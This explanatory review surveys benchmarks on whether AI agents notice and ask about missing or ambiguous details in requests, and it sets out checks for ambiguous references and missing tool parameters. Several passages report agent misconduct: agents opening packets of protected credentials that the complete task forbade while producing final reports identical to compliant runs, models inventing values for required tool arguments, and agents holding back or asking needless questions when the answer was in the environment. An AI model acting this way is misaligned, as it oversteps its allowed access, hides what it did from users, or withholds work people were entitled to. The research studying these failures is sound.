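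The other source of labels is trial runs. Pu and colleagues, for example, delete a piece of information and check whether agents then fail. This bases the label on whether the gap causes failure, but an agent can succeed by luck. If it guesses between two equally likely columns, a single run has an even chance of hiding the gap. Three runs would all succeed only one time in eight, so repetition helps if the agent guesses independently each time.

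Repeated trial runs often fail to reveal a gap in a request, because a model tends to fall back on the same default. In 31 of the 51 tasks in Stoisser and colleagues' test, the correct column is named "val_1". An agent that always chose "val_1" would be right in those 31 tasks however often the evaluator repeated them, so trial runs would show no gap in any of them. Reviewers who read the prompt and the table would find a gap in all 51. When trial runs and reviewers disagree like this, the evaluator should check whether the agent had any evidence for its choice before accepting that it was right not to mention a gap.

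## Which types of gap agents notice

How often agents ask for clarification depends so heavily on the tasks that rates for different types of gap can't be compared across benchmarks. Pu and colleagues deleted details from three sets of tasks by the same method and gave agents a tool for asking the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the tool in 79% of trials on office tasks, 73% on tasks that call external tools and 11% on software repairs. The agent software also differed, because each set ran in that of its original benchmark, according to Scale Labs' summary of the work. To learn which types agents notice, an evaluator has to vary the type of gap and keep the tasks and agents the same.

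### The same task with different information missing

AM-Bench has 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. Huang and colleagues wrote one complete version of each task and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. In a line-counting task, the complete request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The ambiguous-goal version is a request for a suitable summary of the file. The missing-goal version contains only the file's location and a few prohibitions.

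Five models ran every version in four harnesses, three times each. That makes 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs, or 2,880 for each version. Huang and colleagues scored all of them against the complete task:

- Completion means that the agent produced the required result and took the required steps.
- Compliance means that it broke none of the task's restrictions, including any that the request no longer mentioned.
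- Success means both in the same run.

GPT-5.5 marked the run records in which the agent explicitly asked for information or permission, and Huang and colleagues audited its labels. A question counted even if the agent carried on without waiting for an answer. Nobody answered the questions, so an agent that stopped to wait was scored as not completing the task. All figures in the table are percentages of runs.

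| Version | Asked | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request | see below | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2 | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 31.8 | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7 | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 15.6 | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8 | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraint missing | 4.9 | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

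Agents asked about missing goals more than six times as often as about missing constraints, but they still asked nothing in about two thirds of the missing-goal runs, where the request contained no task. Some of these agents stopped instead. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. In 112 of its 141 missing-goal runs, the agent broke no restriction and did not finish. It asked a question in 55 of these runs and stopped without asking in the other 57. Counting every unfinished run as a request for help would have doubled the agent's apparent clarification rate.

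Agents tended to search when the context was unclear. Runs with ambiguous context used 181,000 tokens on average, compared with 107,000 for complete requests, and took ten turns instead of about seven. On the 27 tasks with full records for GLM-5.3 in Codex, 75% of ambiguous-context runs called a tool that led to a distracting source, compared with 1% of complete-request runs. The agents may have noticed the gap and tried to fill it themselves, which is reasonable when the answer might be in the files. But some of the requests included an instruction to search. In a sales-report task, for example, the ambiguous version replaces the name of the authoritative source with an instruction to work out the right context from the available ones.

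The clarification rate treats all gaps alike, including those that did no harm in a particular run. Huang and colleagues therefore also calculate coverage, which considers only failed runs. They weight each failed run by *F*, the share of complete-request runs in which the same model and harness succeeded at the same task. If *C* is 1 when the agent asked and *J* is 1 when the run succeeded, then

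coverage = E[*C*(1 − *J*)*F*] / E[(1 − *J*)*F*],

where E is the average over runs. A failed run counts in full if the agent always succeeds with the complete request, and doesn't count if it never does. Coverage is therefore close to a recall rate for gaps that cost the agent the task. It was 37.0% for missing goals and 12.7% for ambiguous ones, 16.5% and 13.2% for context, and 4.2% and 7.0% for constraints.

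Low coverage limits how much a helpful user's answers could improve success. Huang and colleagues estimated this limit by assuming that runs in which the agent asked a question would succeed as often as the matching complete requests. Under this assumption, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, but only from zero to 3.2% for missing constraints. The estimate is generous because it assumes that the user supplies everything missing and doesn't account for any restriction the agent broke before asking.

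### Missing restrictions

When a request was missing a constraint, agents finished the task in 77.5% of runs, about as often as with a complete request. None of these runs succeeded, because in each one the agent also did something that the complete request forbids. In another 17.8% of runs, the agent broke a restriction and didn't finish the task. In the remaining 4.7%, it complied with the restrictions but didn't finish.

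Part of the explanation is how Huang and colleagues removed the restrictions. In the scheduling task, the missing-constraint version replaces the ban on protected files with an invitation to use validation material, and it also changes the tool descriptions. In the complete version, the descriptions include a warning that a validation packet exposes protected credentials and isn't needed for the task. The missing-constraint version removes this warning and describes the packet as part of the task.

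The zero therefore shows that agents don't suspect an unstated limit when the wording suggests there is none. A human assistant with the same instructions might well open the packet too. The result doesn't show that agents disregard limits, because they complied in 98.7% of runs when the request included them. A fairer test of whether agents notice a missing restriction would delete the ban and leave the warnings in the tool descriptions.

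The ambiguous-constraint version is better evidence. In the scheduling task, it still bans clearly secret material but describes the packet as something the agent uses to complete the submission, so an agent that read both statements had a reason to ask whether the ban covered the packet. Across all 48 tasks, agents asked a question in about one in 17 ambiguous-constraint runs and broke a restriction in more than half.

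A user who checks only the finished work may not be able to tell what the agent did to produce it. In an access-log task, DeepSeek V4 Pro produced byte-for-byte identical reports in all twelve of its runs across two harnesses with either complete or ambiguous-constraint requests. In some of those runs, it had opened a packet of secret material while working on the task.

### How often agents ask when nothing is missing

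Agents also ask questions about complete requests, and a clarification rate means little until this false-alarm rate is subtracted. Huang and colleagues' figures on variation between harnesses imply a minimum for this rate. On complete requests, agents in NullClaw asked 6.3 percentage points more often than the average for the other three harnesses, whose rates had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Because no rate can be negative, those three rates must average about 1% or more to vary that much. NullClaw's false-alarm rate is then at least 7.3%, and the average over all four harnesses is at least 2.5%.

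Agents asked needless questions on at least 2.5% of complete requests, about half the rate at which they asked questions when a constraint was missing. If they asked needless questions equally often on incomplete requests, a missing constraint raised the rate by at most 2.4 percentage points, an ambiguous constraint by at most 3.3, and a missing goal by at most 29.

Suppose one request in five has a gap. By the precision formula from the previous section, up to three quarters of the agent's questions would concern requests with a gap if the gaps were all missing goals. If they were all missing constraints, at most a third would, which is only slightly better than the one fifth expected from asking at random.

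### Differences between models and harnesses

The following table shows clarification rates by model and by harness. The figures are averages of the rates Huang and colleagues report for the 20 pairings, rounded to whole percentages.

| | Goal ambiguous | Goal missing | Context ambiguous | Context missing | Constraint ambiguous | Constraint missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | | | | | | |
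| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15 | 35 | 14 | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20 | 32 | 20 | 21 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7 | 17 | 3 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | 34 | 8 | 20 | 4 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 | 41 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| **Harness** | | | | | | |
| Codex | 9 | 25 | 7 | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| NanoBot | 10 | 30 | 4 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| NullClaw | 25 | 52 | 29 | 27 | 13 | 13 |
| OpenClaw | 8 | 21 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

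The order of the types varies much less across pairings than the rates do. In all 20 pairings, agents asked about missing goals more often than about ambiguous ones or missing constraints. Both results hold without NullClaw, although it accounts for 90 of the 142 missing-constraint runs that contained a question. In 15 of the 20 pairings, agents asked in fewer than 4% of missing-constraint runs.

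Agents do not consistently ask more often about missing context than about ambiguous context. Both GPT models did so in all four harnesses. In the twelve pairings of other models with harnesses, agents asked more often about missing context in four, less often in six, and equally often in two. The overall rates of 15.6% for missing context and 11.7% for ambiguous context therefore depend on which models Huang and colleagues tested, and a different selection could reverse the order.

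The same harness can make one model ask more questions and another ask fewer. When the context was ambiguous, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked clarifying questions in 64% of runs in NullClaw and 1% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs in NullClaw and 17% in OpenClaw. Anyone choosing a harness for its clarification rate would need to test it with the model they plan to use, and should include complete requests in the test, because NullClaw led to more questions on those too.

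### Smaller omissions

The missing-goal requests in AM-Bench leave out the whole task. Pu and colleagues' LHAW benchmark removes only one or two details from each request, which is closer to what a careless user would leave out. It contains 285 shortened requests: 100 from MCP-Atlas (tool use), 85 from TheAgentCompany (office work) and 100 from SWE-Bench Pro (software repair).

Agents attempted each request three times without a simulated user and three times with one. The user answered only questions about the deleted text and otherwise told the agent to use its own judgment. The gain from having a user indirectly measures whether agents noticed the gap, since they could benefit only by asking about the missing detail.

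The next table gives the percentage of MCP-Atlas requests on which the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts, first without and then with a user. It leaves out Gemini 3 Pro because Pu and colleagues give two different overall gains for it.

| Model | Goal | Constraint | Input | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 → 73 | 37 → 78 | 41 → 84 | 92 → 92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48 → 71 | 33 → 78 | 35 → 76 | 75 → 83 |
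| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35 → 67 | 35 → 71 | 35 → 65 | 75 → 92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 → 65 | 33 → 61 | 39 → 65 | 92 → 83 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had solved all 100 complete tasks, so any failure on the shortened versions counts as a loss. When it could ask a user questions, Opus recovered 53% of its losses on tasks missing a goal detail, 65% on those missing a constraint and 72% on those missing an input. GPT-5.2 recovered 44%, 67% and 63%, respectively. Both models recovered the smallest share of losses when a goal detail was missing, whereas goals drew the most questions in AM-Bench.

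The two benchmarks use the word "goal" for gaps of very different sizes. In LHAW, it covers details such as a file's format or a report's contents. For example, one shortened payroll request omits the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings, but it still names the attendance file, the salary file and the spreadsheet to create, which must have a "Total Earnings" column. An agent can start work on that request at once, but it couldn't start if it had only a file's location.

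Agents recover constraints well in LHAW but almost never raise them in AM-Bench. These results are also compatible, because "constraints" refers mostly to missing parameters in LHAW and to limits on the agent's actions in AM-Bench.

The context column is weak evidence of whether agents notice this type of gap, because it covers only 12 requests and agents succeeded on 75% to 92% of them without asking anyone.

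The number of missing details also appears to matter. Pu and colleagues deleted one detail from 38 of the MCP-Atlas requests and two from the other 62. Opus recovered a third of its losses on the requests with one deletion and about two thirds on those with two. GPT-5.2 recovered 43% and 62%, respectively. Pu and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the user having more information to give. Another possible explanation is that a request missing two details is more obviously incomplete. Either way, an agent that asks about a request missing several details may still overlook a single missing date.

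GPT-5.2 didn't ask questions much more often when a gap was harmful than when it was harmless. In one set of trials on the office tasks, it asked in 74% of trials with an outcome-critical gap, which always caused failure, and 73% of trials with a divergent gap, which sometimes did. It also asked in 58% of trials where agents reliably coped without the information, although there were only 15 such requests. GPT-5.2 seems to have reacted more to whether information was missing than to whether it mattered.

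### Vague wording compared with deletion

LHAW's method can delete a detail, replace it with a vague reference such as "the file", or replace it with a generic phrase such as "appropriate format". Pu and colleagues tried all three on the office tasks with one model, Gemini 3 Flash. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 29.6% of the requests with deletions, 27.5% of those with generic phrases and 19.2% of those with vague references.

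Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague reference leads an agent to a confident wrong assumption, while a deletion may let it see that something is missing and ask. This is plausible, because "use the file" reads like a complete instruction and any file the agent opens will seem to satisfy it. But the comparison measured only success, so it did not test whether agents notice deletions and ask about them. The explanation also doesn't account well for generic phrases. "An appropriate format" is no more definite than "the file", yet it did almost no more harm than deletion. The result supports only the claim that one kind of vague wording can be worse than omitting the detail, for one fairly small model on variants of 13 tasks.

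### Whether ambiguity is easier to notice than omission

In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view. They write that ambiguity tends to be visible because the request contains the competing readings, while an omission leaves no such trace, so a model can assume the missing value and answer confidently. They make this claim to motivate a study of how models request missing variables. The study excludes ambiguous requests, so it has no measurements that compare the two.

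AM-Bench appears to contradict Huang, Zhang and colleagues, since agents asked more often about missing goals and missing context than about ambiguous ones. The contradiction is weaker under the definitions Huang, Zhang and colleagues use. They call a request ambiguous when it is uncertain which problem the user is posing, and underspecified when the problem is clear but some information needed to solve it is absent. A request with a missing goal, such as one that gives only a file's location and some prohibitions, poses no clear problem, so it doesn't fit their definition of underspecified well. Without the goal versions, agents still asked about missing context more often than ambiguous context, but the difference is four points and reverses in six of the 20 pairings. For constraints, they asked more often about ambiguous ones, by less than a point. These results don't settle which type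 agents notice more often.

An agent may notice that a phrase is ambiguous only if it looks for a second reading. If it takes "old client records" to mean records that are old, rather than records of former clients, the instruction seems complete and the agent has no reason to reread it. When the ambiguity is in a name, the text may not show it at all. "Send Sam a summary" mentions one Sam, and the other is in the address book. An agent that searches the address book and gets two results will probably notice, but one that takes the first match from its email history may never see the second Sam.

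Agents also notice some omissions more readily than others. If a tool refuses to run without a date, the agent discovers the gap as soon as it calls the tool. If the tool has a default date, or if the user left out a prohibition, the call goes through without revealing the gap. The most important factor may be whether the agent can take its next step without the missing information. This would explain the high detection rate for missing goals, which leave no obvious next step, and the low rate for missing prohibitions, which leave every step open. It would also explain why a vague reference to "the file" can do more harm than omitting the detail entirely, since the vague reference gives the agent something to act on.

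This explanation is a hypothesis, and some of the evidence fits it poorly, since agents given no goal still asked for clarification in only a third of runs. A direct test would make one detail, such as a cut-off date, vague in some requests and delete it from others. Each request would go to one agent whose tool requires a date and another whose tool supplies a default. If the hypothesis is right, the tool should affect the clarification rate more than whether the date is vague or missing.

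### How far the results apply to the four types

The categories in AM-Bench and LHAW only partly match the four types. The closest match for referential ambiguity is ambiguous context in AM-Bench, at 11.7%. Neither benchmark isolates lexical ambiguity, and neither tests unformed goals, since both start from a complete task. Missing parameters are spread over several categories in both, so no single rate describes them. The 4.9% rate for missing constraints is the closest figure for unstated preferences, but it covers only bans on opening or using certain material, not preferences such as how long a summary should be.

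Agents asked least about missing constraints, even though these gaps did the most damage by Huang and colleagues' scoring. A missing constraint cut success by 76.5 points, compared with 64.0 for a missing goal. The scoring is strict, however, because it penalizes agents for breaking a ban they had no way of knowing about.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the five models tested, also drafted the incomplete AM-Bench requests, which Huang and colleagues then reviewed. Drafting the requests doesn't seem to have helped it. Its average clarification rate over the six incomplete versions was 13.2%, in the middle of the range, and it ranked in the top two on complete requests but fourth on incomplete ones.

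## Finding words and references with more than one reading

A procedure for finding ambiguity has to look for alternative readings even when the request seems complete. The following steps combine methods that researchers have described separately for workplace tools, databases and program code:

1. List the content words and referring expressions in the request. A content word has a meaning of its own, as "records" does and "the" does not. A referring expression is a name, pronoun or description that picks something out, such as "Sam".
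2. Write out the candidate readings of each, including different ways of grouping the words.
3. Look for further candidates in the conversation and the environment, i.e., the contacts, files and database entries that the agent can reach.
4. Discard the candidates that the context excludes, and note the evidence.
5. Compare what the agent would do under each remaining reading. If the actions differ, flag the expression.

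The table shows the steps for "Clean up the old client records and send Sam a summary." The address book lists two people called Sam, one on the client team and one in accounts.

| Expression | Candidate readings | What the context adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean up" | Delete the records; correct the errors in them | The user's earlier messages contain both uses | Flag |
| "records" | Client files; gramophone discs | The firm keeps no discs | One reading left |
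| "the old client records" | Client records that are old; records of former clients | The database has a date field and a field that marks former clients | Flag if the two searches return different records |
| "Sam" | Sam on the client team; Sam in accounts | The summary concerns clients | One candidate is likelier, but neither drops out |
| "a summary" | A summary of the records; a summary of the changes | Nothing | Flag |

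If a user asks for a summary about clients to be sent to Sam, and there is one Sam on the client team and another in accounts, the user more likely means the one on the client team. But the Sam in accounts may need the summary for invoices. A job title only makes one reading more likely, while an earlier message such as "Sam from accounts is waiting for this" would show which Sam the user means.

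Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, propose a rule for deciding when the odds are good enough. The agent scores each candidate from 0 to 1 and acts on the best one only if

*s*₁ > τ and *s*₁ − *s*₂ > δ,

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two highest scores, τ is the minimum score and δ is the minimum lead. If the client team's Sam scores 0.8 and the other Sam 0.5, the lead of 0.3 is enough when δ is 0.2 but not when it is 0.4. Suresh Babu and Indukuri's experiment gives no guidance on these values, because they put the rule into practice as prompts that told models to compare the candidates, without calibrated scores. It seems sensible to set δ higher for actions that the agent can't undo. Emailing client data is one of these, so the agent should ask which Sam the user means.

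For step 5, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, give a precise test. They built Orchid, a benchmark of programming tasks with ambiguous descriptions. A description counts as ambiguous only if it has two plausible readings, *I* and *I*′, whose programs give different outputs for at least one input *x*:

F_I(*x*) ≠ F_I′(*x*).

One task is to remove "duplicate occurrences" from a list of numbers. Given [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], one program might drop every number that repeats and return [1, 3, 5], while another might keep one copy of each and return [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. Given [1, 2, 3], which has no duplicates, both programs return the same list.

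An agent handling a single request can check the data it has, whereas a programmer has to allow for every possible input. The agent can run both readings of "the old client records" as read-only searches and compare the results. If both return the same records, it doesn't need to ask which reading the user meant. *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) uses a similar method to label training data for database questions, comparing the query results rather than the wording of the readings.

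The agent should also check each expression separately, because four expressions with two readings each produce 16 readings of the whole request but only eight individual readings.

### Readings that appear only in the environment

"Send Sam a summary" is ambiguous if the address book lists two Sams, but the sentence alone doesn't reveal this. Words for ordinary things can also be ambiguous because of information outside the request. Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARCS*, a benchmark of ambiguous database questions, that ambiguity depends on both the words and the database. "New York" could mean the city or the state, but only the city reading is possible if the database has a column for cities and none for states. Conversely, "the customer's city" is clear in English but has two readings if the database stores a billing city and a delivery city.

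*ABISS* (2026), another benchmark for database questions, has separate categories for these sources of ambiguity. Structural ambiguity arises when the grammar of a question allows several interpretations. Semantic mapping ambiguity arises when a term matches several columns, or a reference fits several people or things. A check can find structural ambiguity from the request alone, but it needs access to the database to find semantic mapping ambiguity.

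Models often fail to find every reading even with that access. Hu and colleagues used six existing databases, chose questions with GPT-4.1's help, and spent about 2.5 hours annotating each question's ambiguous phrases, their readings and the matching queries. The table gives results, in percent, for five of the models they tested on 311 tasks. The last column shows how often a model wrote a correct query when given the right readings.

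| Model | Found every reading | Found every reading and added none | Correct query, readings supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 59 | 0 | 68 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 41 | 9 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 31 | 11 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26 | 14 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 | 8 | 68 |

Under the first measure, a model fails a task if it misses even one reading of one phrase. The models still differ far more in finding readings than in writing queries. GPT-6 Sol wrote better queries than GPT-5 but found all the readings less often, so a builder can't assume that a newer model will be better at this step. GPT-5 found all the readings in 59% of tasks, and in each of those tasks it also listed something the annotators had not.

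Hu and colleagues broke down the results of three models by type of ambiguity. All three did poorly when a term could refer to several calculations, as "sales revenue" can if some orders were refunded. The two weaker models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Coder, also missed structural ambiguity more often than ambiguity in a word's meaning.

Giving a model a list of ambiguity types to look for may help less than it appears to, because the list works best when the test was designed around the same types. On Ambrosia, an earlier benchmark built from a few predefined types, such a list raised o4-mini's share of correct final queries from 52% to 80%. On ARCS, whose ambiguities come from unmodified databases, o4-mini's share rose only from 42% to 46%, and GPT-4.1's fell slightly.

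### How people handle ambiguous references

People leave many ambiguous references unquestioned. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 dialogues from a building task in Minecraft. One player, the architect, sees a target structure and gives instructions to the other, the builder, who places the blocks. Madge and colleagues combined two existing sets of annotations, one marking ambiguous references and the other questions.

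The dialogues contain 182 clarification questions, such as "what color blocks?", and 218 confirmation questions, such as "like that?". Madge and colleagues examined 40 ambiguous references, 24 to part of the conversation and 16 to something in the building space. Only one was close to the subject of a later clarification question. The builders asked mainly about colour, orientation and position, which are missing parameters under the definitions used here.

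Many of the ambiguous references were harmless. When an architect says "that is great", the builder doesn't need to know exactly which blocks "that" covers. In other cases the builder guessed, placed the blocks and then asked whether the result was right. Guessing sometimes created a lot of extra work. After the instruction "now the same thing on the other side", one builder went ahead without asking and later had to make extensive revisions.

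Madge and colleagues then gave language models the same dialogues up to selected points. For the spatial references, where relevance is easiest to judge, Llama 3.3 70B asked five questions that addressed the ambiguity, DeepSeek-R1 8B asked three, and Llama 2 13B asked none, as did the human builders. These counts are small and come from one person's judgement. The prompt also required the models to ask a question whenever an instruction was potentially unclear, so the comparison doesn't show that models are more inclined than people to ask.

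The human rate is a poor target for most agents. The architect watches the structure grow and can correct a misplaced block in the next message, but a user who asks an agent to send an email usually doesn't see it before it goes out. Guessing and then asking "like that?" suits work that the agent can undo while the user is watching.

### Resolving references by common sense

Common sense can eliminate some candidates in step 4 without any search. Earlier research mostly tested models on isolated text. For example, *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a dataset of sentence pairs in which an ambiguity affects whether one sentence follows from the other. Later researchers cite the paper as evidence that even the best models of the time handled ambiguity poorly.

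*It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025) tests ambiguous references in short conversations. Each conversation first mentions two or three things, such as a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and the user then asks a question such as "Why can it fly?" In 227 conversations, common sense leaves two candidates for what the user means, like the helicopter and the owl in this example. In 52 others, it leaves only one, as it would here without the owl. Ellinger and Groh tested five models in five languages, with and without the added instruction "Respond in simple language."

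With one candidate left, every model responded correctly more than 90% of the time in both conditions. With two left, a response counted as correct if it asked for clarification, hedged (e.g., "if you mean the owl") or answered for both candidates. The table shows the percentage of correct responses in English.

| Model | Normal question | Simple language requested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81 | 18 |
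| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 33 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 61 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14 | 5 |

Across all models and languages, asking for simple language raised the share of responses that answered outright, with no hedge or question, from 78% to 97%. Users who ask for simple language, perhaps because they find complex text difficult, are therefore more likely to get a confident guess.

Even the higher scores overstate how well these models would do as agents. A chatbot can explain why both the owl and the helicopter fly, but an agent shouldn't send a confidential summary to two people named Sam because it can't tell which one the user meant. The models rarely asked plain clarifying questions. Averaged over the five languages, GPT-4o did so in 4.8% of normal conversations and 0.1% of simple-language ones, and Qwen3-32B did so in 8.0% and 0.7%.

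Ellinger and Groh told GPT-4o to reason first, using common sense to resolve the ambiguity and asking for clarification if any remained, but its score on normal English questions fell from 81% to 44%. In about half of the cases, it answered for one suitable candidate and ignored the other. An instruction to "resolve" a reference may encourage a model to choose one candidate, when step 4 is only meant to remove candidates that don't fit. Asking separately whether each candidate fits is probably safer, since GPT-4o identified each one correctly when asked about it alone.

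Ellinger and Groh also trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of better responses. Its score rose from 13% to 96% on kinds of ambiguous questions that were not in the training data. But it also began to hedge and ask for clarification much more often when only one candidate made sense.

### When the most familiar reading wins

A model that doesn't list alternatives tends to fall back on a default, often the most common meaning of a word. Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, asked five models to define words with several meanings, such as "bat", without any context. They counted a response as complete if it gave every meaning or made clear that there were others. With a normal prompt, 69–84% of responses were complete. This fell to 22–44% when the prompt asked for simple language, and to 1–16% when it asked for an explanation for a five-year-old. The incomplete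 responses tended to include the more common meanings.

Reminding models that some words have more than one meaning usually helped. The reminder raised Llama 4 Maverick's share of complete responses by 39 percentage points with the simple-language prompt, but lowered GPT-4o mini's by 17 points with the normal prompt. These results suggest that an agent instructed to write simply should list possible readings in a separate step, without that instruction. They don't predict how often an agent will miss the second meaning of "clean up", because defining a word is easier to check than interpreting a request.

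Models also have default readings for ambiguous sentence structures. In "delete the copies of the records that are out of date", either the copies or the records may be out of date. *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution* (2025) reports that models strongly tend to attach such a clause to the nearer noun, here "records". Changing the order of the answer choices made little difference, so the tendency seems to come from grammar rather than answer position.

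Position does matter for references, however. When Ellinger and Groh varied the order of the three things in each conversation and asked for simple language, the models chose the third in 43% of selections on average and the second in 23%. An agent choosing between two contacts named Sam could therefore be influenced by their order in the address book. An easy way to check is to reorder the candidates and see whether the choice changes.

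Running the model several times and comparing the outputs is less reliable. Yang and colleagues compared pairs of programs that GPT-4 wrote for the same description. On one set of tasks, the programs in a pair behaved differently in tests 14% of the time when the description was clear and 28% of the time when it was ambiguous. The increase is a useful signal, but most pairs written from ambiguous descriptions still behaved the same.

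### When a candidate is missing from the lookup

When a search returns one Sam, the agent can't tell whether the firm has only one or the search missed another. The second Sam may be listed as "Samantha" in the address book, or appear only in the list of people invited to a meeting. Suresh Babu and Indukuri therefore recommend that the agent search contacts, recent email threads, calendar attendees and the staff directory, keep every plausible candidate, and narrow the list afterwards.

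A lookup can also fail because the agent made a choice too early and saved it. *Time and Space* (2026), which describes a memory system for personal agents, gives the example of a user who says "mom" for both a mother and a mother-in-law. If the system links the word to one of them at first sight, a wrong link looks like a correct one and is hard to undo with later evidence. The proposed system stores both candidates with any evidence that would tell them apart. A bank transfer marked "mom living expenses" shows that the recipient is probably one of the two, but not which one the user will mean next time. Similarly, an agent that emailed one Sam last month shouldn't record that person as the meaning of "Sam".

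Models can also miss possible readings of words. Saparina and Lapata use one model to write the obvious readings of a database question and a second, specially trained model to add any the first missed. This improved coverage, but generating every valid reading remained hard.

Finding all the candidates doesn't help if the agent then has to pick one without asking. Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested five models on 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" or moving a meeting. When the models had to act without asking, they chose the wrong person, file or event in 26% of runs. The rate was still 26% when the models were given the retrieved candidates. They always chose the right tool, so checking only tool choice would have missed these errors.

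### When the agent flags harmless ambiguity

Suresh Babu and Indukuri's stricter methods required agents to confirm the target before acting and let them ask or hold back if unsure. The agents never acted on the wrong target, but they held back in 68% of runs under one method and 74% under the other. Only about 8% of runs involved a reference that couldn't be resolved from the available information, so in at least 60% of runs the agent held back even though the environment contained the answer.

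Suresh Babu and Indukuri nevertheless report that no agent asked for clarification unnecessarily. Their measure covers only tasks in which a single candidate matched from the start. It leaves out cases where two people were called Alex but other details showed which one the user meant. A builder who tests such a safeguard should also count needless questions in these cases, which step 4 should resolve.

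The same problem appears when models only have to judge a text. Yang and colleagues asked models released between March 2023 and January 2025 whether descriptions of programming tasks were ambiguous, and only about half of the descriptions the models called ambiguous actually were. For lexical ambiguity in one set of tasks, Claude 3.5 had a recall of 97% and a precision of 51%. Each ambiguous description had one clear counterpart, so Claude 3.5 must also have called about 94% of the clear descriptions ambiguous. GPT-4 had a recall of 79% and, by the same calculation, a false-alarm rate of about 64%.

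Such verdicts are easier to check when the model has to write out the readings, because an agent can then test whether two readings differ. Hu and colleagues found several kinds of mistake that this would expose. One model listed "Q4 of 1996 and full year 1997" and the period from 1 October 1996 to 31 December 1997 as different readings, although they cover the same dates. Another mistake was to treat "year" as if it could mean any year when the database had tables only for 2022 and 2023.

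Some choices come up in almost every request, such as how to round a number or what to do about a tie. Hu and colleagues gave the models written conventions for these choices so that the models would not report them as ambiguities. A firm can do the same for its own vocabulary. If its guidelines say that "clean up" means correcting errors and never deleting anything, the agent can discard the other reading in step 4 without asking.

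## Finding missing task parameters

Most tools that an agent can call come with a schema, a machine-readable description of the tool's arguments. Each argument is a named slot for a value, such as a date or an email address, and the schema marks it as required or optional. A builder can use these marks to check for missing parameters systematically, by having the agent fill each required argument from the request and then from whatever it can look up. Any required argument that is still empty is a missing parameter. This check is probably more dependable than waiting for the model to notice by itself, since agents in AM-Bench asked about missing context in fewer than one run in six.

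### The schema check

Suppose the user has confirmed that "Clean up the old client records" means deleting records, and the agent has a tool called `delete_client_records` with this schema:

| Argument | Accepted values | Required | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `database` | Name of a database | Yes | None |
| `before_date` | A date | Yes | None |
| `date_field` | `created` or `last_contact` | No | `created` |
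| `client_status` | `current`, `former` or `all` | No | `all` |
| `keep_backup` | `true` or `false` | No | `false` |

The check has five steps:

1. List the required arguments, here `database` and `before_date`.
2. Look for each value in the request and the conversation. The user mentioned client records but named no database, and wrote "old" but gave no date.
3. Search the environment for the values still missing. The agent finds only one database of client records, which fills `database`. It finds no retention policy, so nothing fills `before_date`.
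4. Write down where each value came from.
5. Report every required argument that is still empty, here `before_date`.

If the firm's files contained a seven-year retention policy, the agent could calculate the date in step 3 without asking. Otherwise, asking the user directly for the date is usually enough.

The agent has to know which tool it will use before it can run the check. A tool that corrects spelling mistakes, for example, might not need a date. An agent that is unsure what "clean up" means should therefore settle that first or run the check once for each tool it might use.

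A filled argument can still be wrong, because the check only finds missing values. If a messaging tool requires a `recipient`, the name "Sam" passes the check even if the firm employs two people called Sam. The agent needs the procedure for ambiguous references to catch values that could refer to more than one thing.

A tool may also require arguments that the user won't know, such as a session number or an internal reference code. The builder should mark these arguments and have the software supply them, or the check will produce false alarms.

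### Where the check fails

The most direct failure is that the model invents a value. A model writes a tool call as text, so nothing prevents it from putting 1 January 2020 in `before_date`. The tool accepts any correctly formatted date, and the check finds no empty argument. According to *AskToAct* (2025), models given queries with unspecified tool parameters tend either to make up the parameters or to leave them unknown. The paper presents a way to train models to ask about these parameters, using clarification dialogues built from existing tool-use data.

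Step 4 offers some protection without any training. If every value must have a source, such as a phrase in the request, a tool result or a written rule, the agent can treat any value without a source as missing. Ordinary software can check that the phrase or result exists, but it can't as easily check that the source supports the value. For example, an agent might cite the word "old" as its source for the date 1 January 2020.

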